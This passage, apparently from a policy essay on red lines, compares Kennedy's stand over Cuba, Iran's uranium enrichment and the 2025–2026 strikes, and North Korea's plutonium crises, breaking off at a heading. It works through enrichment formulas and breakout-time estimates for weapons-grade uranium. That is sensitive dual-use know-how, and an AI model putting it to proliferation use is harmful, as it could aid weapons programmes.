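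Kennedy and Khrushchev both used "defensive", but they defined it differently. Kennedy classified a weapon mainly by what it could reach, while Khrushchev classified it by its purpose and maintained that the missiles were there to protect Cuba from an American invasion. In a letter of 26 October he compared them to a cannon, which is defensive if it guards a border and offensive if an army masses around it. Kennedy would have found this hard to refute in the abstract, since the United States had its own nuclear missiles in Turkey, under a 1959 agreement (Chang and Kornbluh 1998), and called them defensive.

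Kennedy and Khrushchev never settled what made a weapon offensive. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove "the arms which you described as offensive". He accepted Kennedy's list of weapons but not his definition of the term.

Kennedy and Khrushchev then had to settle which weapons counted as offensive. The Soviet Union had sent 42 Il-28s, light jet bombers that could carry nuclear bombs. American planes photographed their crates on a ship's deck in late September, and Kennedy saw the pictures by 11 October, but he did not declare that Moscow had crossed his line. He mentioned the bombers in his speech on 22 October, and after 28 October his government insisted that Khrushchev's promise covered them. Khrushchev objected that the planes were twelve years old and no longer counted as offensive weapons. The argument lasted until 20 November, when Kennedy told reporters that the bombers would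 leave within 30 days and that he was lifting the naval blockade.

The Soviet forces also had short-range missiles, called Lunas, that could carry nuclear warheads. At a 1992 conference in Havana, the Soviet general Anatoli Gribkov caused alarm by seeming to say that the local commander had authority to use them against an invasion. Historians later established that he needed orders from Moscow. *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* (Coleman, 2007) shows that American officials knew of the Luna launchers in 1962. A tape of 26 October records a briefing on them for Kennedy and his advisers, who had no proof that nuclear warheads were in Cuba but assumed they were. McNamara and others later said they had known nothing of such weapons at the time, and many accounts repeat this largely mistaken claim.

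The Lunas were ground-to-ground missiles, which Kennedy had warned against in September. They could hit Guantánamo, ships near the coast and an invading army, but they could not reach any American city, and Kennedy chose to tolerate them.

| Soviet forces in Cuba | Kennedy's response |
|---|---|
| Anti-aircraft missiles and fighter aircraft | Accepted them as defensive |
| Medium-range missiles | Demanded their removal |
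| Il-28 bombers | Overlooked the crates at first, then demanded the bombers' removal |
| Lunas and other short-range missiles | Lifted the blockade while they were still there |
| Combat troops | Lifted the blockade while thousands were still there |

In practice, Kennedy enforced his red line against weapons that could reach American cities but tolerated others that his September wording seemed to forbid.

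### The military effect and the broken promise

Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether the missiles made the United States much less safe. The United States could have launched about 3,000 nuclear weapons in a first salvo and the Soviet Union about 250, according to the Arms Control Association. On 16 October, Bundy asked how much the missiles changed the strategic balance. McNamara said that the Joint Chiefs thought they changed it substantially, but that he thought they did not change it at all. The Chiefs had reason to think so, because the planned force would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles able to hit the United States, and an attack from Cuba would have come with less warning. But the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities without the missiles in Cuba.

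The next day, Sorensen's *Summary of Agreed Facts and Premises, Possible Courses of Action* (1962) recorded general agreement that the missiles would not significantly alter the balance of power, but that the United States could not tolerate them if it wanted allies and enemies to keep believing its commitments.

Kennedy had already made the same point with more regret on the evening of 16 October, when he told his advisers that he should have said in September that the United States didn't care about missiles in Cuba. Because he had said he would not allow them, he thought the risks would grow if he did nothing. Bundy's remark on 4 September, before the warning went out, also supports this point, since he doubted then that missiles would require any action. Most of the advisers had expected never to have to act on the promise, but it was now one of their main reasons for risking war.

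There were other reasons. Congressional elections were three weeks away, and Kennedy's critics would have attacked him over the missiles even if he had said nothing in September. Khrushchev had also lied about them, and Kennedy feared that he would next try to force the Western powers out of Berlin. Sorensen later thought nobody would ever know for sure why Khrushchev had sent them, according to *NU alum remembers Cuban missile crisis* (Nebraska Newspapers, 1999). Lebovic's complaint that physical indicators distract governments from a rival's goals applies here, but the narrow focus also helped, because Kennedy could demand that the missiles leave without first deciding what they were for.

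### A deadline and a way to comply

On 16 October General Marshall Carter of the CIA estimated that the missiles could be operational within two weeks and could then be fired at very short notice, according to an extract from the tapes on the website Alpha History. This gave the advisers a deadline, because bombing would become more dangerous once any surviving missiles might be fired in response. It also gave them several days to argue in secret. The political scientist Alexander George stressed the value of this time for deliberation in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*.

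Kennedy and his advisers moved away from an immediate air strike. At a meeting on 20 October, McNamara argued for a blockade, according to the official record, *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (JFK: The Last Speech, 2026). He admitted that getting rid of the missiles this way would take a long time and that the United States would have to offer something in return. He thought it too risky to threaten an air attack if Khrushchev refused to remove them.

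The deadline passed without an attack. By 27 October the CIA judged that five of the six medium-range sites were fully operational. That evening Kennedy offered a public pledge not to invade Cuba and a private promise to withdraw the missiles from Turkey, while his brother warned the Soviet ambassador that time was short. Khrushchev agreed the next morning. The deadline had put pressure on both leaders to settle, but Kennedy had not committed himself to attack when it arrived.

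Khrushchev could also prove that he was complying. Fidel Castro refused to let international inspectors into Cuba, so Soviet crews took the launch sites apart in view of American planes and carried the missiles home on the decks of ships, where the Americans counted 42. The proof was good enough to end the crisis, but it was not perfect, since no American counted the warheads as they left. Coleman describes persistent rumours of hidden missiles, and on 1 November Rusk wondered aloud whether the withdrawal might be "a gigantic hoax".

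If a red line forbids deploying weapons, a country that crosses it can reconsider and visibly remove them. A nuclear test cannot be reversed in this way, because the country cannot undo the explosion or forget what it learned. AI would present the same difficulty as a test, because a developer that deleted a forbidden model could not easily show that it had kept no copy.

### How much the declaration contributed

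It was easier to set a clear limit on the missiles than on most military threats. Planes could photograph them, analysts could work out their range, and ships could take them away. Kennedy's demand was therefore clear, and both sides could tell when Khrushchev had met it. Stating a limit achieved less by itself, since the September statement also covered combat troops and the Americans let thousands of them stay.

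But nothing about the missiles required the red line to be there. The Soviet Union could already hit American cities, the United States had put similar missiles next to the Soviet Union, and Kennedy tolerated shorter-range nuclear weapons in Cuba itself. His warnings turned one step in a long build-up into a public test of whether he meant what he said. The red line was therefore partly a focal point that Kennedy created, and he could create it in a few hours because there was a suitable object to attach it to.

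## Iran's uranium enrichment and breakout time

Kennedy could tie his red line in Cuba to a physical object, but governments have mostly defined their red lines for Iran's nuclear programme by numbers, such as a percentage of uranium-235, a weight in kilograms or a count of machines. For years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, measured these numbers closely. Iran is therefore a good test of whether a point on a rising curve can serve as a threshold. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025 and began a much larger war in February 2026. Nobody has shown that Iran had made weapons-grade uranium before either attack.

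### How centrifuges enrich uranium

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form whose atoms split easily enough to drive a bomb or an ordinary reactor. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power stations need 3 to 5 per cent, and specialists usually call uranium weapons-grade at about 90 per cent. The two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by only about 1 per cent.

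Engineers first turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. They feed it into a centrifuge, a thin upright cylinder that spins so fast that its wall moves at roughly the speed of sound or faster. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant links many of them in a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. A cascade that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators feed the product in again or rearrange the pipes. Other governments therefore worry about enrichment even when its declared purpose is peaceful.

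Specialists measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which are proportional to the time the machines have to run. The formula is:

SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

F is the mass of uranium that goes in, P is the mass of enriched product and W is the mass of waste, all in kilograms. xf, xp and xw are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. V, the value function, is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238 and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. The formula adds the values of the product and the waste, then subtracts the value of the uranium that went in. The masses must balance in total (F = P + W) and for uranium-235 alone (F·xf = P·xp + W·xw).

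### Why 60 per cent is so close to 90

Suppose a country wants 25 kilograms of uranium at 90 per cent, roughly enough for a simple bomb, and leaves 0.3 per cent of uranium-235 in its waste. The two balances give a feed of 5,456 kilograms of natural uranium and 5,431 kilograms of waste. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass and subtracting the feed from the other two gives 44 + 31,345 − 26,566, or about 4,820 SWU.

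The country could also start with uranium it had already enriched. Repeating the calculation for different starting levels shows how much work would be left.

| Starting level | Uranium needed | Work left to reach 90% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 5,456 kg | 4,820 SWU | None |
| 5% | 477 kg | 1,390 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 114 kg | 460 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 38 kg | 110 SWU | 98% |

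Almost all the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent is done by the time it reaches 60 per cent, even though 60 is only two-thirds of 90. We can see why by counting atoms, ignoring the uranium-235 lost in the waste. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 per cent, the plant has to remove about 860 of the others. It then has to remove 105 more to reach 20 per cent, 23 more to reach 60 per cent, and only 4 more to reach 90 per cent.

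None of these levels marks a sudden physical change. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report to the agency's board, defines highly enriched uranium as uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more. A bomb made from uranium below that level would be impractically large, but uranium at 19 per cent and uranium at 21 per cent differ little. The 90 per cent figure is also a convention. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was enriched to about 80 per cent on average, and a country could build a bomb from 60 per cent uranium if it accepted a heavier device that used more material.

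### Calculating breakout time

Breakout time is the estimated time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The simplest calculation divides the enrichment work remaining by the work the state's centrifuges can do in a year. Most estimates put the output of the IR-1, Iran's first centrifuge model, a little below 1 SWU a year. If we assume 0.8, the results for 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent are as follows.

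| Number of IR-1 machines | Starting material | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 | Natural uranium | 14 months |
| 5,060 | 300 kg of gas at 3.67%, then natural uranium | Just under 12 months |
| 10,000 | Plenty of uranium at 5% | 2 months |
| 5,060 | Plenty of uranium at 60% | 10 days |

The second row uses the main limits in the 2015 nuclear deal, and the third is close to Iran's position before it. The last row combines the machines the deal allowed with the kind of stockpile Iran built up after 2021. A stock of 60 per cent uranium shortens the estimate far more than doubling the number of machines would. A country could cut the ten days to five by leaving its waste at 20 per cent uranium-235. This would halve the work but use 44 kilograms of material instead of 38.

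Breakout time depends just as much on the quantity needed for a bomb. The IAEA uses a figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is contained in about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent or 42 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. Some weapons specialists think a skilled designer could build a bomb with far less, and halving the quantity halves the breakout time. The simple formula also leaves out breakdowns, any secret plant, and the days or weeks that operators would need to rearrange the cascades and fill them with gas. Two honest analysts can therefore calculate quite different breakout times from the same inspection report.

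A country that has broken out does not yet have a bomb. In *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025), a FactCheck.org article, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that Iran would at that point have only the raw materials. He thought Iran would need several more months to build a crude device, and longer to make one small enough for a missile. Shawn Rostker, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, estimated that a deliverable weapon would take several months to more than a year.

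Analysts nonetheless watch the enrichment stage because it takes place in large plants that inspectors can visit. The shorter the breakout time, the faster they would have to detect a breakout. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. That leaves plenty of time to respond if breakout takes a year, but a country that needed only a week could finish between two routine monthly checks. Inspectors did visit Iran's main enrichment plants more than once a month.

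### Netanyahu's diagram

On 27 September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, showed the United Nations General Assembly a cartoon of a bomb with a lit fuse and lines marked 70 and 90 per cent. He drew a red line just below the fuse to argue that the world must stop Iran before it finished the second of three stages of enrichment. He cited Kennedy's stand over Cuba as a red line that had prevented a war.

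The percentages in the diagram measured progress towards a bomb, though many viewers took them for levels of enrichment. The first stage was low-enriched uranium and the second was uranium enriched to about 20 per cent. The figures of 70 and 90 per cent happen to match the shares of work in the table above, so the diagram was more physically accurate than its critics acknowledged. It was still confusing, because 90 per cent is also the usual enrichment level for weapons-grade uranium.

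Netanyahu gave a sensible reason for choosing enrichment: the plants were large and visible, whereas Iran could build a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom. He estimated that Iran would finish the second stage of enrichment by the following summer at the latest, and would then be months or even weeks from having enough material for its first bomb.

Analysts translated Netanyahu's red line into a quantity, roughly 240 kilograms of gas enriched to 20 per cent, which would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran stayed below that amount by converting part of its 20 per cent gas into solid material for reactor fuel, and it stopped enriching to 20 per cent under an interim agreement reached in November 2013. Netanyahu's diagram may deserve only a little of the credit, because Iran had begun the conversion before he spoke and was also under heavy economic sanctions.

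The United States did not adopt the line. President Barack Obama had promised to stop Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon, which would have let him wait longer. Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, talked about a "zone of immunity", the point after which Iran's plants would be too well protected for Israeli bombs to reach. His threshold depended on Israel's weapons as well as Iran's progress. The United States had heavier bombs, so the two allies could disagree about how much time was left to strike the same plant.

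### The one-year target of the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear agreement with the United States, Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia. American negotiators estimated that Iran was then two to three months from breakout. They had worked out what limits would extend that to at least a year, so that other governments would have time to detect a violation, argue about it, try sanctions and still be able to use force.

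They reached the target by limiting each factor in the calculation. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power-station fuel, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas. It could use 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges for enrichment and had to put thousands of others into storage under IAEA seal. It also had to stop enriching uranium at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. The limit on centrifuges was to last ten years, and the limits on enrichment level and stockpile were to last fifteen.

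None of these numbers marks a natural break, so they are a pure case of a manufactured focal point. Their precision helped with monitoring, but people still disagreed about what they meant. Critics who assumed that Iran would quickly reinstall its stored machines calculated a breakout time well below a year. Others objected that the limits would expire and breakout time would then shrink again, even if Iran had obeyed every rule.

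"No enrichment at all" would have been a simpler line, similar to Schelling's example of no poison gas. Iran had long refused to accept it, insisting on a right to make its own fuel. In 2025 the American government again demanded that Iran stop all enrichment.

### From 3.67 to 60 per cent

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019, first the 300-kilogram limit on its stockpile and then the 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment. It resumed enrichment to 20 per cent in January 2021. In April, days after sabotage at its main plant at Natanz, it announced that it would enrich to 60 per cent, saying it wanted the material for medical isotopes.

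Iran chose enrichment levels that outsiders would notice, and it announced them. Each step was a protest and a bargaining chip as well as a technical advance. The timing of the move to 60 per cent suggests that an attack on a nuclear programme can prompt a country to cross the next threshold.

No government went to war over any of these steps. In early 2023 IAEA inspectors at Fordow found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, within a few points of weapons-grade. Iran attributed this to unintended fluctuations in the process. A few particles are no use for a bomb, and Iran had not started stockpiling uranium at that level. Other governments protested and asked for explanations.

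Meanwhile Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, estimated the breakout time at one or two weeks. On 10 June 2025 General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, told the Senate that Iran could make its first 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in about a week and enough for up to ten weapons in three weeks. The 60 per cent stock had almost doubled in the previous six months.

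### The strikes of June 2025

The IAEA later calculated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the bombing began on 13 June 2025, including 9,040.5 kilograms in the form of gas (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, 2026).

| Enrichment level | Uranium in gas form |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
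| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that, by the IAEA's yardstick, the 60 per cent uranium would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. That figure naturally drew attention. By the arithmetic used earlier, the uranium at up to 5 per cent could have supplied about a dozen more bombs, though each would have taken about twelve times as much work. A threshold set only at 60 per cent would have excluded this less enriched uranium.

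Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate on 25 March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that Iranians were breaking an old taboo on discussing such weapons in public. On 31 May the IAEA reported no credible signs of a current, undeclared and organised weapons programme, but called Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent a matter of serious concern.

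Trump rejected the intelligence finding, telling reporters on 17 June that he did not care what Gabbard had said and that Iran had been "very close" to a weapon. Three days later he said his intelligence agencies were wrong. Gabbard's office tried to reconcile the two positions by arguing that a country could be very close to a bomb without building one. This is reasonable if "close" refers to uranium, but not if it means that Iran had decided to make a weapon. The public debate did not keep these two meanings separate.

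Israel attacked first, and Netanyahu (2025) announced the attack in a speech, *Operation Rising Lion*. He said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, had in recent months taken unprecedented "steps to weaponize" it, and could produce a weapon within a year, perhaps within a few months. He also cited Iran's plan to build thousands more ballistic missiles. He did not claim that Iran had enriched uranium to 90 per cent or that it had crossed the line on his 2012 diagram, although it was by then far past that line.

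*Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025) gave the Security Council a longer explanation by the foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar. Sa'ar wrote that a "critical development" in Iran's covert weapons programme had prompted the operation, and that this was the last opportunity to stop Iran. He mentioned the rapid production of highly enriched uranium but gave no percentage or weight. He also did not say what the critical development was, so other governments could not check the most important part of his case.

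The United States joined in on 22 June, bombing three nuclear sites. Vice President JD Vance had relied more directly on the enrichment level, writing that Iran had enriched uranium far above the level any civilian purpose required, which had been true for four years.

Several other things had changed before Israel attacked. In her March testimony Gabbard described damage to Iran's defences and its allied militias during the Gaza war, which would have made an attack less risky. Trump had given Iran sixty days to accept a new nuclear deal, and he pointed out that Israel struck on the sixty-first. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, mainly because it had cooperated poorly over undeclared material and sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to see it on 13 June, but the attack began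 that morning.

### The war of February 2026

After the June strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It agreed to a procedure for inspections in September, but declared that agreement over in November when the agency's board demanded more information. In February, Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections untenable.

By then the dispute was about much more than uranium. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of people while suppressing protests, and Trump threatened to intervene. The United States assembled its largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with IAEA director general Rafael Grossi present as an adviser. On 27 February the IAEA said the talks were ongoing and that it expected technical discussions in Vienna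 the following week.

The United States and Israel attacked the next morning. The first strikes killed Khamenei. Iran retaliated across the region, including against data centres in the Gulf, and the war has continued in various forms since.

Trump gave his reasons in a recorded address, printed in Arab News' *Read US President Trump's statement on Iran in full* (2026). He said the June 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme and that Iran had since tried to rebuild it. He named no enrichment level, quantity or breakout time. He spent more of the speech on Iran's missiles, navy, militias and attacks on Americans since 1979, and he called on Iranians to take over their government.

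The evidence for rebuilding was thin. Before the attack, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had acknowledged that Iran was no longer enriching uranium, though he thought it was working towards being able to do so again. On 18 March Gabbard submitted written testimony to the Senate saying that Iran had made no effort since June 2025 to rebuild its enrichment capability (Hall and Schneid, 2026). She left this out when she spoke, and told the senators that Iran had been "trying to recover" from the severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Both versions could be true, since a country might clear rubble or protect its tunnels without rebuilding any centrifuges, but they leave very different impressions.

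The formal justifications were broader still. The United States told the Security Council on 10 March that it was defending itself and Israel (McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*). In a later legal memorandum, the State Department listed destroying Iran's missiles, missile production and navy first, and preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon last (reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library, 2026, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*).

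A former government lawyer rejects this case in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. He argues that the administration never showed an imminent threat, that the talks had not reached a dead end, and that the date was reportedly chosen because of a chance to kill the supreme leader. He also quotes the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, who wrote in a resignation letter that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Rubio explained the timing differently, but also without reference to a nuclear threshold. He said that Israel was about to attack and Iran would have hit American bases in response.

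### Whether enrichment levels set off the attacks

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, more than four years after Iran announced enrichment to 60 per cent, so crossing that level doesn't explain the timing. Nor does a short breakout time, because American officials had been giving a figure of one or two weeks for almost a year. In Bas and Coe's model, a state attacks when its rival's bomb seems imminent. But the material for an Iranian bomb had been imminent for so long by June 2025 that no one could use the breakout estimate to decide when to act.

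The enrichment level was still more than an excuse for Israel's attack in 2025. Iran had so much 60 per cent uranium that Israel could not safely wait for it to start making weapons-grade material, since Israel might have had only days to find out and respond. The stockpile also made any sign of work on a weapon more alarming. If an Iranian scientist had tested detonators in 2016, when the nuclear deal was in force, Iran would still have needed about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. In 2025 it would have needed about a week. Without the stockpile, Netanyahu could hardly have claimed that a bomb was only months away.

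Enrichment was also the part of the argument that others could check, because the stockpile was in the IAEA's public reports. Netanyahu's claim about weaponisation rested on secret intelligence, and American agencies did not share his conclusion. A government in this position may be tempted to cite the public number alongside the secret claim to make the claim more credible. Debs and Monteiro's argument about transparency applies to only half of this case, because Iran's enrichment was fairly open but its intentions and any work on a warhead were not. Israel said it was acting on what was hidden.

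International law gives governments another reason not to name a level as their trigger for an attack. Many states accept force in self-defence against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a capability that might become dangerous later. In 1981 the United States joined the rest of the Security Council in condemning Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor, according to Just Security. An attacker therefore has an incentive to describe a preventive war as a response to something new and urgent. Netanyahu did so, but in the same speech he essentially described prevention when he said that the hardest decision for a leader is to stop a danger before it has fully materialised.

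In 2025, enrichment was most plausibly both a cause of Israel's attack and an argument for it. It created much of the danger that Israel wanted to remove, but Iran's military weakness, the state of the talks and Israel's intelligence about weapons work probably had more influence on the timing. In 2026, enrichment was mainly an argument. Iran was not enriching, American aims extended to Iran's navy and government, and in early April Trump said he did not care about the enriched uranium because it was so far underground. The stockpile was a real problem in the negotiations, where Washington wanted Iran to give it up, but no known change in it would explain an attack on 28 February.

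Thresholds may have had more influence on Iran than on its attackers. Iran kept enrichment at 60 per cent for four years when it could have reached 90 per cent in days. It may have believed that the last step would bring an attack, or it may simply have found 60 per cent more useful for bargaining. Its restraint did not protect it in either case. A red line deters a government only if it expects to be safe as long as it doesn't cross the line, and a government watching Iran's experience could decide that having a bomb is safer than stopping just short of one. Just Security gives this as one way the war could encourage proliferation.

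### A stockpile that inspectors cannot find

The attacks badly damaged the Iranian plants but also ended most of the measurement that had made the thresholds visible. In February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency was relying on commercial satellite images and could not tell what the vehicles were doing. In June the IAEA said it could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile. It also did not know how many centrifuges Iran had, because it had not seen inside the workshops that made them since February 2021.

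The IAEA also does not know the exact location of the new enrichment plant that Iran declared the day before the 2025 attack, or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. Iran has said only that the plant came under attack.

At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). He had not received it when his agency's board met in November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that there was no technical obstacle to visiting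 the bombed sites and accused Iran of stonewalling.

The IAEA and Western governments believed in early 2026 that most of the 60 per cent uranium had survived. The three enrichment plants known to have been working in June 2025 are destroyed or badly damaged, so Iran may need a long time to enrich it further. But the uranium needs little more enrichment to reach weapons grade. A few hundred working IR-1 centrifuges could make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from that stock within months, and a hall of that size is much easier to hide than Natanz. Anyone who estimates Iran's breakout time now has to guess both how much of the uranium Iran can reach and how many centrifuges it can run.

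## North Korea's crossing of declared limits

North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests and flown missiles that can probably reach any American city, and no country has attacked it. Israel and the United States bombed Iran even though it had stopped short of weapons-grade uranium. American presidents declared a series of limits as North Korea's program advanced. Some were worded in ways that made them easy to cross, but even when North Korea had plainly crossed one, the United States was not willing to start a war over it.

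### The reactor fuel of 1994

North Korea's first route to a bomb was plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. To obtain it, operators have to shut down the reactor, remove the used fuel rods, let them cool and then separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. *Preventing North Korea's Nuclear Breakout* (Litwak, 2017) traces American efforts to block this route. North Korea finished a small reactor at Yongbyon in 1986 and shut it down for a time in 1989. The CIA later estimated that the rods removed then could have yielded enough plutonium for two bombs.

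In November 1993 President Bill Clinton warned that North Korea would not be allowed to develop nuclear weapons, The Independent reported. Nobody in Washington knew whether it had already done so. A month later Defense Secretary Les Aspin seemed to suggest that the United States could accept the programme as it stood, because North Korea was making no more plutonium. Within a week Secretary of State Warren Christopher said that Washington was "in no sense" tolerating it, according to *U.S. Seeks to Undo N. Korea A-Arms Drive* (Los Angeles Times, 1993).

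In April 1994 North Korea announced that it would shut the reactor down again and unload about 8,000 fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for four or five bombs. IAEA inspectors wanted to test some of the rods to see whether they were the reactor's first load, as North Korea said, or replacements for rods removed in 1989. Aspin's successor, William Perry, warned that the United States would seek United Nations sanctions if the unloading went ahead without inspectors. North Korea began unloading the rods on 14 May anyway, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Defusing North Korea's Nuclear Threat*.

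Five days later, the American government had still not settled "what actions trigger what sanctions", according to a secret White House memo, *Principals' Committee Meeting on North Korea* (Poneman, 1994). The next day the president's senior advisers agreed to offer new talks on 1 June, unless the IAEA found that North Korea had diverted more material or had made it impossible to reconstruct the reactor's history. On 2 June the IAEA reported that the fast pace of the unloading had made this reconstruction impossible. The United States began to campaign for sanctions, and North Korea declared that it would treat them as an act of war.

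Perry also had a plan to bomb Yongbyon. Ashton Carter, one of his senior officials, recalled in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) that the planners were confident they could collapse the reactor and bury the plutonium without sending a radioactive plume downwind. The danger was that North Korea would respond by starting a general war, which General Gary Luck, the American commander in South Korea, expected to cause a million casualties and cost a trillion dollars. South Korea's defence minister told Perry that in another war "the country will be totally wiped out", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2014).

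Litwak writes that the Clinton administration rejected the strike. In *William Perry*, a 2003 Frontline interview, Perry said the administration never rejected it but set it aside while trying everything else. He said they were willing to risk a war but not to start one. Kennedy had made a similar choice when he blockaded Cuba.

Perry was briefing Clinton on sending more troops to South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. North Korea's leader, Kim Il-sung, had told Carter he was prepared to freeze the programme. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea stopped its work at Yongbyon and kept the rods in storage under inspection. In return, the United States and its allies promised fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bomb material.

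The agreement put off the question of what had happened in 1989, so the United States in effect gave up Clinton's original limit and settled for a ban on making more plutonium. That ban held for eight years, longer than any other limit in this history. Inspectors on site checked whether North Korea complied, North Korea received benefits for complying, and it had reason to think that Washington might risk a war.

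### The end of the freeze, 2002–2003

In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea, on thin evidence, of secretly enriching uranium. The CIA estimated that a plant could be working by the middle of the decade, but by 2007 American officials were conceding that their information was sketchy, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007). The journalist Selig Harrison had already questioned the accusation in *Did North Korea Cheat?*. North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a large enrichment plant in 2010, so it had a programme by then, but this did not settle how far the programme had got in 2002.

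The United States and its allies suspended the oil shipments in November 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and in January became the first country to announce it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Litwak thinks Washington made a bad trade, because it gave up a freeze on a plutonium programme of known size to confront a uranium programme of unknown size.

Inspectors could no longer see the 8,000 rods. In *The Crisis Last Time*, a January 2003 New York Times article, Ashton Carter and Perry warned that North Korea could extract plutonium for about five bombs within weeks and then move it anywhere. Moving the plutonium would cross a real threshold for anyone considering an attack, since bombing Yongbyon would then do little good. Perry thought North Korea might reach that point by May.

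President George W. Bush's government told North Korea that reprocessing would be "a serious escalatory step", according to Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Efforts to Stop the Spread of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, but did not say what would follow. On 23 May Bush declared that he would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea, although the CIA believed that it already had one or two. Nautilus Institute's *Agreed Framework* shows that American agencies had made no definite public claim about this in the later 1990s, but had stated the belief with growing confidence since late 2001.

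A senior official told reporters that the U.S. government had chosen not to draw red lines because North Korea would push up to any line and then cross it to provoke a response (The Washington Times (2003)). This spared Bush from making a specific promise that he might have to break, but it also left North Korea with no particular step that it had reason to avoid.

In April 2003 North Korea told American diplomats that it had finished reprocessing the rods, according to the Arms Control Association, and it repeated the claim in July. The U.S. government had warned against reprocessing but was reluctant to believe that it had happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Administration Can't Verify N. Korea Claim* reported that tests for a gas released by reprocessing had been inconclusive and that officials suspected a bluff.

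A 2003 opinion article in the Taipei Times listed the steps North Korea had taken that year and complained that American leaders had played down every one. North Korea had left the treaty, taken the rods out of storage, renounced an agreement with South Korea to keep the peninsula free of nuclear weapons, threatened a test and announced that it was building bombs. Outsiders could easily tell these steps apart, unlike the addition of a 5,001st centrifuge. But each brought the bomb only a little closer, so none seemed worth a war that might kill hundreds of thousands of people. A programme with distinct stages can therefore be as easy to advance gradually as one without them.

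Bush had already begun to accept a weaker limit. In early May 2003, Dawn, citing The New York Times, reported that he thought it unlikely he could stop North Korea from producing plutonium and wanted to prevent its export. An official summarised his view as "the central worry is not what they've got, but where it goes". South Korea's president had ruled out military action of any kind.

### The 2006 test

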